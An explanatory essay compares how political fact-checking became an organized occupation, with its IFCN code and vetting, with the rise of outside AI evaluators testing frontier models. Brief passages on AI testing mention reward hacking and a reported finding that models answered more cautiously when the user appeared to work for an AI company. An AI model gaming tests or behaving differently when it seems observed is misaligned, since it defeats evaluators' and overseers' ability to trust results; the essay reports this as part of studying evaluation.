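# How fact-checking became a profession and what that predicts for AI evaluation organizations

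## What do fact-checkers and AI evaluators do, and why compare them?

Fact-checkers are people and organizations that research claims others have already made public and publish verdicts on their accuracy. A claim may come from a president's speech, a campaign advertisement or a rumor on social media. The work grew in about twenty years from a handful of American projects into a worldwide occupation with its own network and code of principles. Technology companies became some of its main customers, but much of the income from them has since disappeared, and critics have attacked fact-checkers as partisan.

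AI evaluators do a comparable job for AI. They are organizations outside an AI company that test its models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) or review its safety practices, and report what they find. Most of the attention goes to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged these companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to confirm that they had. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) found no accepted standard for what a rigorous audit involves. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persisted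 about the field's science and independence.

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators both judge powerful parties, mostly without legal power to make them act on the judgment. A fact-checker cannot make a senator retract a false statistic, and an AI evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw usually has to persuade the company or the public to care. Their influence depends on whether other people trust them. Fact-checkers have had longer to learn what earns or destroys that trust, which is the main reason to compare the two.

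### Checking a public claim

In its older sense, "fact-checking" means verifying an article before it is published. *Time* magazine, founded in 1923, had a research department, staffed entirely by women, that checked names, dates and other facts. *The New Yorker* and *Reader's Digest* took up the practice, as Beaudreau recounts in *Historical Shifts and Present Tensions*. A checker of this kind works for the publisher, argues with the writer in private and removes mistakes before readers see them. The journalist Craig Silverman coined the term "external fact-checking" for the work of outsiders who check claims that are already public. These outsiders have no authority over the speaker and can only publish what they find.

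In a July 2014 campaign debate, Governor John Kitzhaber said that Oregon "is the most trade-dependent state in the nation." PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, rated the claim False. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair 2013) describes how staff look for claims to check in speeches, advertisements and interviews. They ask whether each statement rests on a verifiable fact, may mislead, matters, is likely to be repeated by others, and would make an ordinary listener wonder if it was true. Kitzhaber's claim is a good candidate because it is a ranking that trade figures can confirm or refute. PolitiFact does not check opinions, so it would not have rated a statement that Oregon is a wonderful place to run an export business.

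FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, also has a rule about whose claims to look at. According to its guide *Our Process*, its staff try to give equal time to Republicans and Democrats by reviewing what both say in the same venues, such as the Sunday talk shows.

Next, the checker asks the speaker for evidence. Both organizations put the burden of proof on whoever made the claim. If the evidence holds up, FactCheck.org drops the matter, because it concentrates on claims that are false or misleading. The number of FactCheck.org articles about a politician is therefore not a measure of that politician's honesty, since most accurate statements never appear. If the evidence falls short, or none arrives, the staff do their own research. They start with primary sources such as roll-call votes, federal employment data and company filings, and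 consult outside experts when needed. PolitiFact lists its sources with every verdict so that readers can judge for themselves.

At PolitiFact, the writer then recommends one of six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, and a panel of at least three editors decides. Brooks Jackson, the journalist who helped found FactCheck.org, rejected such scales as unscientific, and Beaudreau describes disagreement among fact-checkers about them. Jackson's objection has some force, because choosing between adjacent ratings takes judgment. "Half True" covers a partially accurate statement that omits important details, while "Mostly False" covers one with an element of truth that ignores critical facts. FactCheck.org relies on a written explanation instead of a rating. In most cases, four people who did not work on the story review the explanation before it is published.

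When errors still get through, both organizations correct the article and attach a note saying what changed. If the mistake is significant, PolitiFact reconvenes its panel and may issue a new rating.

### Testing an AI model from outside

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Other evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer system. Outsiders may run such tests themselves. OpenAI also invites them to review its own methods, or asks specialists to probe a model with tasks from their field.

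Before work on an unreleased model begins, the evaluator and the company negotiate terms, including which models, data, documents and staff the evaluator can access. The company has more bargaining power. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to yield useful results. OpenAI gave assessors of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, early checkpoints (snapshots saved during development) as well as the candidates for final release, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute also lists access to a "helpful-only" or base model, which lacks the training and filters that hold back harmful answers. An evaluator has reason to want both the unfiltered model, to see what the system could do if its safeguards failed, and the release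 candidate, to see how well those safeguards work.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests private from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator without this privacy is hard to trust, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 offered evaluators "zero data retention" on request, where technically feasible, so that the company would not store their exchanges with the model. Access to people may matter more than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor gets no more done with a million documents than with none.

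The evaluator then gives the model tasks and scores what it does, which can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal said that testing responsibly whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require the team to bid against governments for information about them, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

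Evaluators have to interpret the scores that models get. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because the evaluator gave it poor tools. It may also pass by finding a shortcut to the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test was built to examine and what evidence there is that the result is valid.

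Testing an AI model is also harder than fact-checking a trade statistic because the model may react to the tester. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Partly because the science is so young, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does not think independent evaluations can yet certify a system as safe, but it does think they can check companies' claims and push companies to do better.

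AI companies often review evaluators' reports before publication. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, evaluators who tested the released model on their own could publish without asking, but those who tested it before release had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could also redact confidential material from their reports. Even with review, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its full report on GPT-5. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI has since issued principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out.

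Testing a model without the company's approval is closest to what fact-checkers do, but it is possible only after release, which may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training, which requires the company's consent.

### What makes an occupation a profession

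Sociologists have not agreed on a definition of a profession, as *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of nurses who prescribe drugs, acknowledges. Perry (2018), in *The 2017 John Gaus Award Lecture*, quotes a workable definition from the scholar William Sullivan. Members of a profession have specialized training in a codified field of knowledge, the public recognizes their right to regulate their own standards to some degree, and they commit themselves to public service beyond their own economic welfare. Fact-checking fits this definition loosely at best. The couple who started Snopes, one of the oldest fact-checking sites, were hobbyists with no background in journalism, and nobody needs a qualification to start a fact-checking site or to evaluate AI models. It is more useful to ask how far each occupation has moved toward being a profession than whether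 it is one.

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical process by which they become professions. *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?* summarizes the stages: people start doing the work full time, training schools open, practitioners found an association, and laws and rules to govern the work come later. A formal code of ethics also comes later. Wilensky expected very few occupations to reach the authority of medicine or law. But in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) recalled with astonishment how many leaders of professional associations had written to him for help in achieving professional status.

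Wilensky thought readers had overlooked the article's most original point, which is about the kind of knowledge an occupation has. If that knowledge is too general, lay people feel they already have it, and if it is too narrow, someone can reduce it to a routine. Fact-checkers seem to have the first problem, since anyone who can read a budget table may feel able to dispute a verdict. AI evaluators may have the second, because a company can run a fixed set of automatically scored questions itself. Wilensky's data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers also suggested that colleagues have less control over professional norms when members of an occupation are oriented toward clients, which is a concern for any occupation with a few large customers.

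Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, rejected the idea of a uniform sequence. His book *The System of Professions* (1988) treats the professions as rivals within one system, competing for jurisdiction, the accepted right to judge and deal with a certain kind of problem. Psychiatrists, for example, once claimed to know more than lawyers about personal responsibility for crime. Such contests do not always end with one winner. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (Jappe, Pithan and Heinze, 2018) gives two examples in its account of Abbott's theory: architects and engineers divide the work of building, and nursing accepted a position subordinate to medicine. Rivals press their claims before the public, the law and other professionals, and base them on abstract knowledge, the general principles that let an expert diagnose a new case. An occupation needs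 this knowledge to defend its territory, because any occupation can obtain a license or write an ethics code, as Abbott remarks in a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008).

In Wilensky's account, an occupation with an association and a code is partway along a known path to becoming a profession, but in Abbott's it could have both and still lose its work to a competitor. Fact-checkers compete with ordinary political reporters and with the moderation staff of social media companies such as Meta and TikTok. AI evaluators compete with the safety teams inside AI companies and with government institutes.

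### Legitimacy, independence and capture

An occupation that wins a jurisdiction has gained legitimacy. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by its society's norms and beliefs. *Legitimating the Role of a New Profession in a Marketised Healthcare System* applies this definition to hospital social workers in China. Because legitimacy is a perception, it may not match the accuracy of an organization's work. A fact-checker can be right nearly every time and still lack legitimacy with half the country, and an AI evaluator can be widely seen as legitimate while running weak tests.

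An assessor is independent when it can choose what to assess, how to assess it and what to publish without being controlled by anyone with a stake in those choices. A company that decides which risks an evaluator may test reduces the evaluator's independence, even if it never interferes with the findings. UK AISI expects outside evaluations to draw legitimacy from their independence and from the absence of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of risks. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway an assessor's judgment, or that a reasonable outsider would think could sway it.

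Capture is the process by which an assessor comes to serve, intentionally or not, the interests of those it assesses or depends on. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." A contractual right to publish does not prevent this kind of capture.

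### Predicting from one occupation to another

One occupation's history supports a prediction about another only if the same mechanism is at work in both and the conditions it needs are present. For example, if fact-checkers lose a large customer, it does not follow that AI evaluators will lose theirs. The mechanism might be that a company which voluntarily buys outside judgment stops buying once the expense or political trouble outweighs the benefit. To predict the same for AI evaluators, we would need to know whether they depend on a few such buyers and whether those buyers are free to leave. The prediction would fail if a law required the buyers to keep paying.

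Jappe and colleagues collected 169 new metrics, proposed since 1972, for judging scientific research by how often other researchers cite it. Outsiders and newcomers produced many of them, and no community of specialists had the authority to say which were sound. Universities and funding agencies wanted routine assessments before experts could agree on methods, so the companies that owned the citation databases came to set the standards in practice by choosing which metrics to distribute. AI evaluation meets some of the same conditions, since its methods are unsettled and AI companies control access to unreleased models. It is not yet clear whether evaluators can organize well enough to settle the methods themselves.

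The history of fact-checking can show that a course of events is possible and how it came about. But even if fact-checking closely resembles AI evaluation, its history can't show how often similar occupations follow the same course. Fact-checking is a single case, and it draws attention because its fortunes changed so sharply. Wilensky studied eighteen occupations and still had to explain the ones that departed from the typical process.

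## How did fact-checking become an organized occupation?

In 2008 the world had 11 fact-checking sites, according to *Misinformation spreads, but fact-checking has leveled off* (2023), part of a yearly census by the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group at Duke University. By 2024 there were more than 450. Fact-checkers depend on other people's trust, and they won it first from some prominent journalists, then from a university, readers, prize juries and foundations in turn.

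### Checking campaign advertisements

In the 1980s, *The Washington Post* printed short articles correcting President Ronald Reagan's errors alongside its reports of his news conferences. Former colleagues remembered the practice so differently that Dobbs (2011), in *The Rise of Political Fact-checking*, counted the cases and found that the paper had checked eight of Reagan's 46 news conferences this way, four of them in 1982. Walter Pincus, a Post reporter, recalled the public asking why the paper did not leave Reagan alone. After that, Pincus said, reporters left it to the Democrats to catch Reagan's mistakes.

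After the 1988 presidential campaign, David Broder, the Post's political columnist, wrote that the press had failed to expose Republican smears against the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, and that reporters needed to be blunter about falsehoods. PolitiFact's *Remembering David Broder* recounts that Broder then used the column to praise newspapers that checked campaign claims, with examples that readers sent in. By the fall of 1990 these checks were a regular part of campaign coverage. A paper would print the text of a candidate's commercial with a reporter's analysis of whether it was true. Some papers called this a "truth box" and others an "ad watch," according to FineLine's *Media monitoring of TV campaign ads* (1990). The founders of both FactCheck.org and PolitiFact have named Broder as their inspiration.

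Newspapers did not keep up their ad watches, however. *Newspaper Adwatch Stories* (Bank, 2007) examined 7,693 articles from the archives of 34 large American newspapers and identified 1,336 that judged the accuracy of a political advertisement. Of these, 108 were from 1992 but only 94 were from the whole 1999–2000 election cycle. The count excluded articles that merely reported one candidate's complaint about another's ad, which may explain part of the drop. Adair (2018), in *A fact-checking milestone*, recalls the checks of the 1990s fading into "a mush of on-the-one-hand, on-the-other-hand journalism," which would not have counted either. Ad watches were one assignment among many for political reporters, and editors could stop assigning them.

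### A university and a vice president

FactCheck.org, which went online in December 2003, made checking politicians somebody's main job. Brooks Jackson had checked campaign ads for CNN in 1992. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited him to fact-check the 2004 election with the help of one young researcher. Jamieson brought the backing of the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center and what Adair calls "academic cred." Beaudreau points out that the university's money also protected the site from the economic pressures on newsrooms.

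During the televised 2004 vice-presidential debate, Dick Cheney, the Republican vice president, promoted the site, and hundreds of thousands of visitors crashed its server. "We had arrived," wrote Jackson (2018) in *Our 15th Anniversary*. The British television network Channel 4 started its own FactCheck in 2005, with informal advice from the Americans.

American newspapers also returned to checking ads. Bank's team found 336 ad watches in the 2005–2006 cycle, and 28 of the 34 papers it studied ran at least one, up from 19 in 1992. It is hard to say how much FactCheck.org contributed to this, because Bank worked for the same Annenberg center as FactCheck.org, and Dobbs recalls that political bloggers were also pressing newspapers to check more.

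### Winning over other journalists

Two newspapers started fact-checking projects in 2007, and both projects met resistance. Bill Adair, the Washington bureau chief of Florida's *St. Petersburg Times*, proposed PolitiFact. The paper's political editor liked the idea but said, "I want nothing to do with it." In an essay for the Duke Reporters' Lab, Adair attributes this to political reporters' fear of displeasing the officials they covered. The paper's other editors freed Adair from running the bureau so he could write sample fact-checks, and they let a small team build a separate website.

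Michael Dobbs proposed *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column partly out of regret over the paper's coverage before the Iraq war. Before the 2003 invasion, the Post had filled its front page with the Bush administration's allegations against Saddam Hussein and put most of the doubts on inside pages. Dobbs blamed the convention that reporters quote both sides and let readers decide. Because most leading Democrats were not opposing the administration, reporters had little opposition to quote. Robert Kaiser, a former managing editor of the Post, thought instead that reporters had just not done their job.

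An early Fact Checker column shows what was new. In October 2007, Republican presidential candidate Rudy Giuliani said in a radio ad that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82 percent in the United States but would have been only 44 percent in England "under socialized medicine." The Post's first story discussed the ad's appeal to New Hampshire voters. Then readers, some of them doctors, called Dobbs to question the numbers, and cancer researchers pointed to data showing little difference in mortality between the two countries. Dobbs gave the claim four Pinocchios, the column's worst rating. A Giuliani aide protested that a journalist was ethically obliged to give both sides without expressing an opinion. Dobbs replied that reporters may reach conclusions if the evidence supports them.

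Giuliani eventually stopped using the line. Dobbs estimated, from impression rather than a count, that politicians stopped repeating a false claim in perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the cases the column checked.

Only other journalists could settle whether the aide was right about the ethics, and they soon sided with Dobbs. Jackson emailed FactCheck.org's readers to welcome PolitiFact, whose traffic had been very low until then. In November 2007 the Annenberg center held a conference in Washington where journalists reported that the public liked fact-checks. The Associated Press made fact checks a priority in 2008 and had Jackson run a training seminar for its staff, according to Poynter (2012). In 2009 PolitiFact's coverage of the 2008 election won the Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting, the most prestigious award in American journalism. This made it much harder for an editor to argue that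 a serious newspaper should not publish verdicts.

*Deciding What's True* (Graves, 2013), a dissertation on fact-checkers as a new class of journalists, argues that they were a professional reform movement that reached the center of the elite American news media. The word "reform" fits because fact-checkers wanted to change how political reporters worked, and most fact-checkers did not want to leave journalism for a new profession.

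PolitiFact also began to teach its method. From 2010 it licensed its name and rating scale to local news organizations, whose mistakes could have damaged the brand. Adair had an intern study how McDonald's and Subway maintain quality in their franchises. PolitiFact then adopted the chains' methods. Adair trained the new fact-checkers in each town, gave them a manual and took part in their editing and ratings for several weeks.

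### From a seminar room to an association

Outside the United States, many fact-checkers were not journalists. Some worked for groups that promote good government, and others came from popular movements such as the Maidan Revolution in Ukraine. They had little contact with one another until June 2014, when Adair, by then a professor at Duke, brought about 50 people together at the London School of Economics. The meeting became an annual conference called Global Fact.

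Charitable foundations paid for the first two meetings. At the second, in 2015, the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism training center in Florida, announced that it would house a permanent organization for fact-checkers. According to Beaudreau, the National Endowment for Democracy and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, supported it with $300,000 in grants. The organization, named the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), opened that October. The foundations funded what no single newsroom would pay for, such as training, conferences and shared standards.

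In *From Movement to Institution*, Graves and Lauer (2020) studied how the meetings changed the field. At least one of them attended each of the first six meetings, and they coded 145 hours of sessions by topic and format, using agendas, recordings and their own notes. At the two London meetings, practical methods, impact, funding and groups introducing their projects together took up about 70 percent of the time. The mood was welcoming. Participants argued passionately in a debate on rating scales, but nobody tried to impose an answer. But a reporter from the French newspaper *Le Monde* complained privately about all the activists at the 2015 meeting and never came back.

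The conference first held sessions on standards in 2016, in Buenos Aires. Adair had prepared for these sessions the year before by raising the problem of "weaker journalism" and commissioning a comparison of fact-checks from six outlets. In September 2016 the IFCN published a code of principles with 35 signatories. Three months later Facebook announced that it would work with fact-checkers to flag posts and would accept only signatories as partners, which made the code much more important. Collective decisions took up 31 percent of conference time in 2018 and 22 percent in 2019, when members argued over whether the IFCN should speak for them or just connect them.

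This is good evidence about what fact-checkers discussed together, but weaker evidence about how they worked in their own organizations. The researchers were also not entirely outsiders, since one of them had carried out the comparison for Adair. A later study, *How to grow a transnational field* (2025), analyzed who took part in the first eight years of the conference and identified an elite tier of organizations that shaped the field, with the IFCN in a pivotal role. It treats the whole process as deliberate institution-building. Fact-checkers set out to form an association and did so quickly.

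### Do fact-checks change what people believe?

Fact-checkers often cite research showing that their work is useful. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a brief from the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, cites dozens of scientific studies to rebut powerful people and companies who say fact-checking doesn't work. The research supports the narrower claim that people who read a fact-check usually end up with more accurate beliefs about what it checked.

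A meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues, *Fact-Checking* (2020), pooled 30 studies with 20,963 participants. On average, fact-checks moved political beliefs toward accuracy by 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact-check was more accurate than about 61 percent of the people who did not. The effect was weaker when fact-checks used a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim or dealt with campaign statements. The first and third of these conditions apply to PolitiFact, which became known for rating campaign statements on a truth scale. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also reduced the effect considerably.

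Most early research on corrections came from Western countries. For *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, testing 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries. Fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas exposure to the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

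According to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021), three fact-checking organizations (Full Fact in Britain, Africa Check and Argentina's Chequeado) planned this study with the two academics and decided in advance to write up the findings whatever they were. That decision guards against burying a bad result, but the organizers could still have chosen fact-checks that were likely to do well.

A larger experiment, Porter, Velez and Wood's *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (2023), found smaller effects. It tested fact-checks by IFCN signatories on 10,600 people. For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a fact-check. They tested two claims in every country, that the Gates Foundation profits from vaccines and that mRNA vaccines alter people's DNA, and one claim specific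 to each country. Fact-checks improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5 percent of the scale's range, compared with about 15 percent in the four-country study. The people most skeptical of vaccines changed their minds least.

It is less clear how long corrections last. In the seven countries where the researchers could reach participants again, 39 percent of the improvement remained after two weeks, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey et al., 2022) followed people in the United States and Britain over several surveys and found that the improvements disappeared within weeks, even among people who saw fact-checks repeatedly. These studies give no reason to think that a single fact-check changes a belief permanently.

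These experiments measured beliefs, so they don't show that fact-checks change votes. Porter and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior in the vaccine study, where they asked unvaccinated people how likely they were to get the vaccine. Fact-checks made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Participants also had to sit through the material, while outside an experiment people can scroll past a fact-check or never see it.

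Elections may be an especially hard case for fact-checkers, because the voters they hope to inform have the strongest reasons to resist. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested articles debunking rumors about French politics. The articles worked much less well on French participants than on Americans, who had less at stake, and supporters of Emmanuel Macron changed their beliefs more than supporters of Marine Le Pen.

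### Growth and decline

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the latest count from the Duke Reporters' Lab, lists about 180 fact-checking projects active at the end of 2016. The total peaked at 464 in 2024 and had fallen to 437 by June 1, 2026. Growth had slowed well before 2025, from a net gain of 79 projects in 2019 to a rough balance of openings and closures in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing.

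The lab revises its totals whenever it finds projects it had missed. A year earlier, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) put the total for the end of 2024 at 451, 13 fewer than the current figure. The number of openings in 2025 may therefore rise too, but a revision of that size would not cancel out the year's net loss of 23. Adair, one of the field's founders, directs the lab, but someone trying to promote the field would probably not have published these figures.

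The best-known closure was the Post's Fact Checker. Glenn Kessler, who had revived the column after Dobbs, took a buyout in July 2025. The paper did not appoint a successor and ended the column after almost 20 years. Kessler called the failure to find a replacement "a tragedy." The annual conference has also shrunk. Organizers expected about 500 people in Oslo in 2022, and there were more than 300 in Vilnius in June 2026 (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

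Even so, there are more than twice as many fact-checking projects as in 2016. They work in 116 countries, and new ones have opened recently in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Is fact-checking a profession?

Fact-checkers completed some of the stages that Wilensky found in the history of older professions. They started doing the work full time, formed an association and adopted a code. But they did not set up a training school. PolitiFact has manuals and the IFCN offers online courses, but no fact-checker has to take a course before publishing a verdict. Fact-checkers also never gained a license or an exclusive right to the work.

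Fact-checkers probably should not want a license, even though legal regulation is one of the usual steps toward becoming a profession. Licensing would threaten the independence that makes a fact-checker worth reading, because a government could then decide who was allowed to contradict it. More than 80 fact-checking projects work in countries that Reporters Without Borders considers particularly dangerous for journalism.

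Abbott's theory explains the closing of the Post's column better than Wilensky's does. In Abbott's terms, fact-checkers won a jurisdiction but hardly tried to keep competitors out of it. Graves made this point in "Boundaries Not Drawn" (2018), which was based partly on the London meetings. Professional journalists in the movement were willing to share authority over fact-checking with non-journalists. By early 2020, nearly half of the world's fact-checking outlets were outside newsrooms.

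American fact-checkers urged other reporters to copy them. They succeeded well enough to reduce the need for specialists. The Duke Reporters' Lab gives the spread of fact-checking among other journalists and researchers as one reason the number of dedicated outlets stopped growing. *The Dispatch*, a conservative American site, shows how fact-checking can continue without being a separate occupation. It published only one piece in its fact-checking section between October 2025 and June 2026, but its editor, Steve Hayes, told Ryan that other articles had contained fact-checks that weren't labeled as such.

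Fact-checking is therefore an organized occupation, but not a profession in either sociologist's sense. In the United States it is largely a specialty within journalism. A hospital needs surgeons to operate on people, but the Post could drop its fact-checker and either leave the work to its political reporters or stop doing it.

Fact-checkers signed a shared code 27 months after their first international meeting. AI evaluators might agree on one just as quickly, but a code would not stop an AI company from having its own staff do the evaluations.

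## What does the fact-checkers' code require, and who enforces it?

The IFCN's code of principles began in September 2016 as a statement of ideals that fact-checkers could sign without proving anything. Four months later the IFCN was vetting everyone who had signed it, because Facebook had decided to accept only signatories as partners.

### Drafting the code

At the June 2016 conference in Buenos Aires, Adair warned that several groups in the Duke database mainly checked one party or side. "That's not fact-checking; that's advocacy," he said. The participants then discussed a statement of principles. In *What do fact-checkers around the world have in common?* (2016), Angie Drobnic Holan of PolitiFact, who later became the IFCN's director, proposed a preliminary list: transparency, fairness, thoroughness, independence and accountability. The British fact-checker Full Fact says on its page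 *International networks* that it also helped develop the code.

The finished text, IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles*, had five commitments. Some of the wording was close to Holan's, including the promise to let the evidence dictate the conclusions, but the code left out thoroughness. Signatories promised to hold everyone to the same standard, but the code set no minimum for that standard. It offered signatories "principles to aspire to in their everyday work," and nobody checked whether they followed them.

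### From ideals to an entry condition

Facebook announced its partnership plan on December 15, 2016. ABC News had signed the code two days earlier, and the Associated Press signed on the day of the announcement, so some large news organizations probably knew about the plan beforehand. In January 2017, after consulting the existing signatories, the IFCN introduced an application process that they also had to complete. Four organizations passed on March 8: Africa Check, FactCheck Georgia, The Conversation's FactCheck in Australia and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Another 40 stayed on a list headed "unverified," with a notice that being listed did not imply endorsement.

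Facebook paid its partners, so access to that income now depended on the code. The Armenian fact-checker CivilNet followed the usual order. It said in its application to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) that it joined the IFCN in 2023 and was working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, by July 2024.

The number of verified signatories rose to 60 by January 2019 and 82 by the end of 2020 (Orsek and Ozsoy, *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*, 2020). It later reached 182 (Poynter, *As threats grow, fact checkers double down on standards*, 2025). It has probably stayed near that level, since the 141 organizations that answered the survey for IFCN's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) made up 77.5 percent of signatories. Facebook cannot account for all of this growth, because the number of fact-checking projects worldwide more than doubled over the same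 years.

### What an applicant has to show

The current version, IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, has 31 criteria, almost three times as many as the version it replaced in 2020. Some limit who may apply. An applicant must be legally registered and free of editorial control by a state, party or politician, although it may take government money if the assessor finds that the money is clearly separate from the editing. It must also have published at least one fact-check a week for six months, or for a year if its country already has five signatories.

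The IFCN publishes its assessments, and one of them, Raymond Joseph's *RMIT FactLab*, shows what kind of evidence it wants. RMIT FactLab was a fact-checking unit at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology in Australia, and Joseph assessed its application for renewal in October 2023.

The commitment to nonpartisanship and fairness requires an organization to apply the same standard to equivalent claims, no matter who made them. The organization must not concentrate unduly on one side, support parties or advocate policies. The IFCN asks for ten fact-checks from the past year that demonstrate this, along with links to the organization's published policies on choosing claims and on its staff's political activity. FactLab barred its staff from belonging to political parties or advocacy groups and said it would dismiss anyone who broke the rule.

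The second commitment is to transparency of sources. Readers should be able to repeat the research, so a fact-check must identify its significant evidence and link to it where possible. Since 2020 signatories have also had to check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one exists. This requirement restores some of the thoroughness that the first code left out. For these criteria, the assessor examines a random sample of applicants' work instead of asking them to submit examples, so they can't show only their best.

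For transparency of funding and organization, an independent fact-checker must have a web page that details every source providing 5 percent or more of its revenue. It must also explain who has editorial control, publish biographies of its key staff, and give readers an easy way to contact it. FactLab named its funders but told Joseph that the breakdown was confidential, so readers couldn't tell how much it depended on each one. Joseph still marked it compliant. In 2020 the IFCN excused one applicant from the funding page because publishing it could have put people in danger.

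The commitment to transparency of methods requires a signatory to explain publicly how it selects, researches and writes its fact-checks, and to invite readers to suggest claims. The assessor also checks whether sampled articles include evidence on both sides and whether the writer tried to contact the person who made the claim.

The last commitment is to an open and honest corrections policy. Readers must be able to find the policy easily, and the applicant usually shows the assessor corrections it has already made. Many applicants explain what their policy covers but not what it excludes, and the IFCN sends those policies back for changes. If the fact-checker belongs to a media company, that company must have an honest corrections policy too.

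### Application, vote and renewal

In 2020 an applicant paid $200 and the IFCN paid the assessor $350, covering the difference with money from Luminate, a philanthropic organization. Assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the applicant's country. If something is missing, they usually ask for changes before deciding. Joseph asked FactLab to describe its chain of command in writing and to add a contact link to its main menu, and FactLab did both within six days.

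The assessor's recommendation then goes to the IFCN's advisory board. In 2020 the board had 15 seats, 11 for people from signatory organizations and up to four for independent members. An application needed six votes, and the independent members could not vote on it. This left the decision to other fact-checkers, who know the work but may also know the applicant or compete with it. Members abstain when their own organization comes up. The founders of Factchequeado (2023), a Spanish-language fact-checker in the United States, did so.

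Signatories originally had to renew every year, and those with five successful renewals now renew every two years. The volume of work slowed decisions, which took 45 days on average in 2020. The wait later grew to as long as 10 months before falling to about six. The IFCN stopped taking new applications for a time to clear its backlog and reopened in January 2024, as the Nigerian fact-checker Dubawa reported. According to a notice on the IFCN's *Signatories* page, organizations whose status has expired may still be waiting for renewal.

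The board turns some applicants away. In the first eleven and a half months of 2020, the IFCN accepted 81 applications and rejected more than 15 after giving the applicants a chance to improve. The usual reasons were lack of legal registration, too few fact-checks, too few on matters of public interest, links to a state or party, and poor sourcing. Registration is hard to get in some countries, because the government can refuse to register organizations that criticize it. In 2019, the IFCN rejected OpIndia, an Indian site that supports the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. In 2024, it reviewed 226 applications and certified 116, though some of the others may still have been under review.

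The strongest evidence that vetting had an effect is that applicants made many small changes to pass. They added funding pages, staff biographies and corrections policies to their websites. Susca, in *The Journal.ie*, first marked the Irish fact-checker partially compliant on one section, then compliant after it revised that section. A voluntary pledge would probably have produced less disclosure. It is harder to say whether the fact-checks themselves improved, because the IFCN's figures cover applications and complaints, not errors.

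### Complaints and sanctions

Anyone can email the IFCN to allege that a signatory has broken the code. IFCN's *Complaints Policy* sets out responses that increase in severity. For a minor lapse, IFCN staff talk privately to the signatory. For a more serious one, the IFCN publishes a statement that includes the agreed steps. It can suspend a signatory to give it time to correct a serious violation, or while the IFCN investigates one. As a last resort, it can withdraw signatory status, and the organization then cannot reapply for two years. Read literally, the policy allows withdrawal only if the violation is very serious, the signatory deliberately concealed information in its application, and the two sides cannot agree on a solution.

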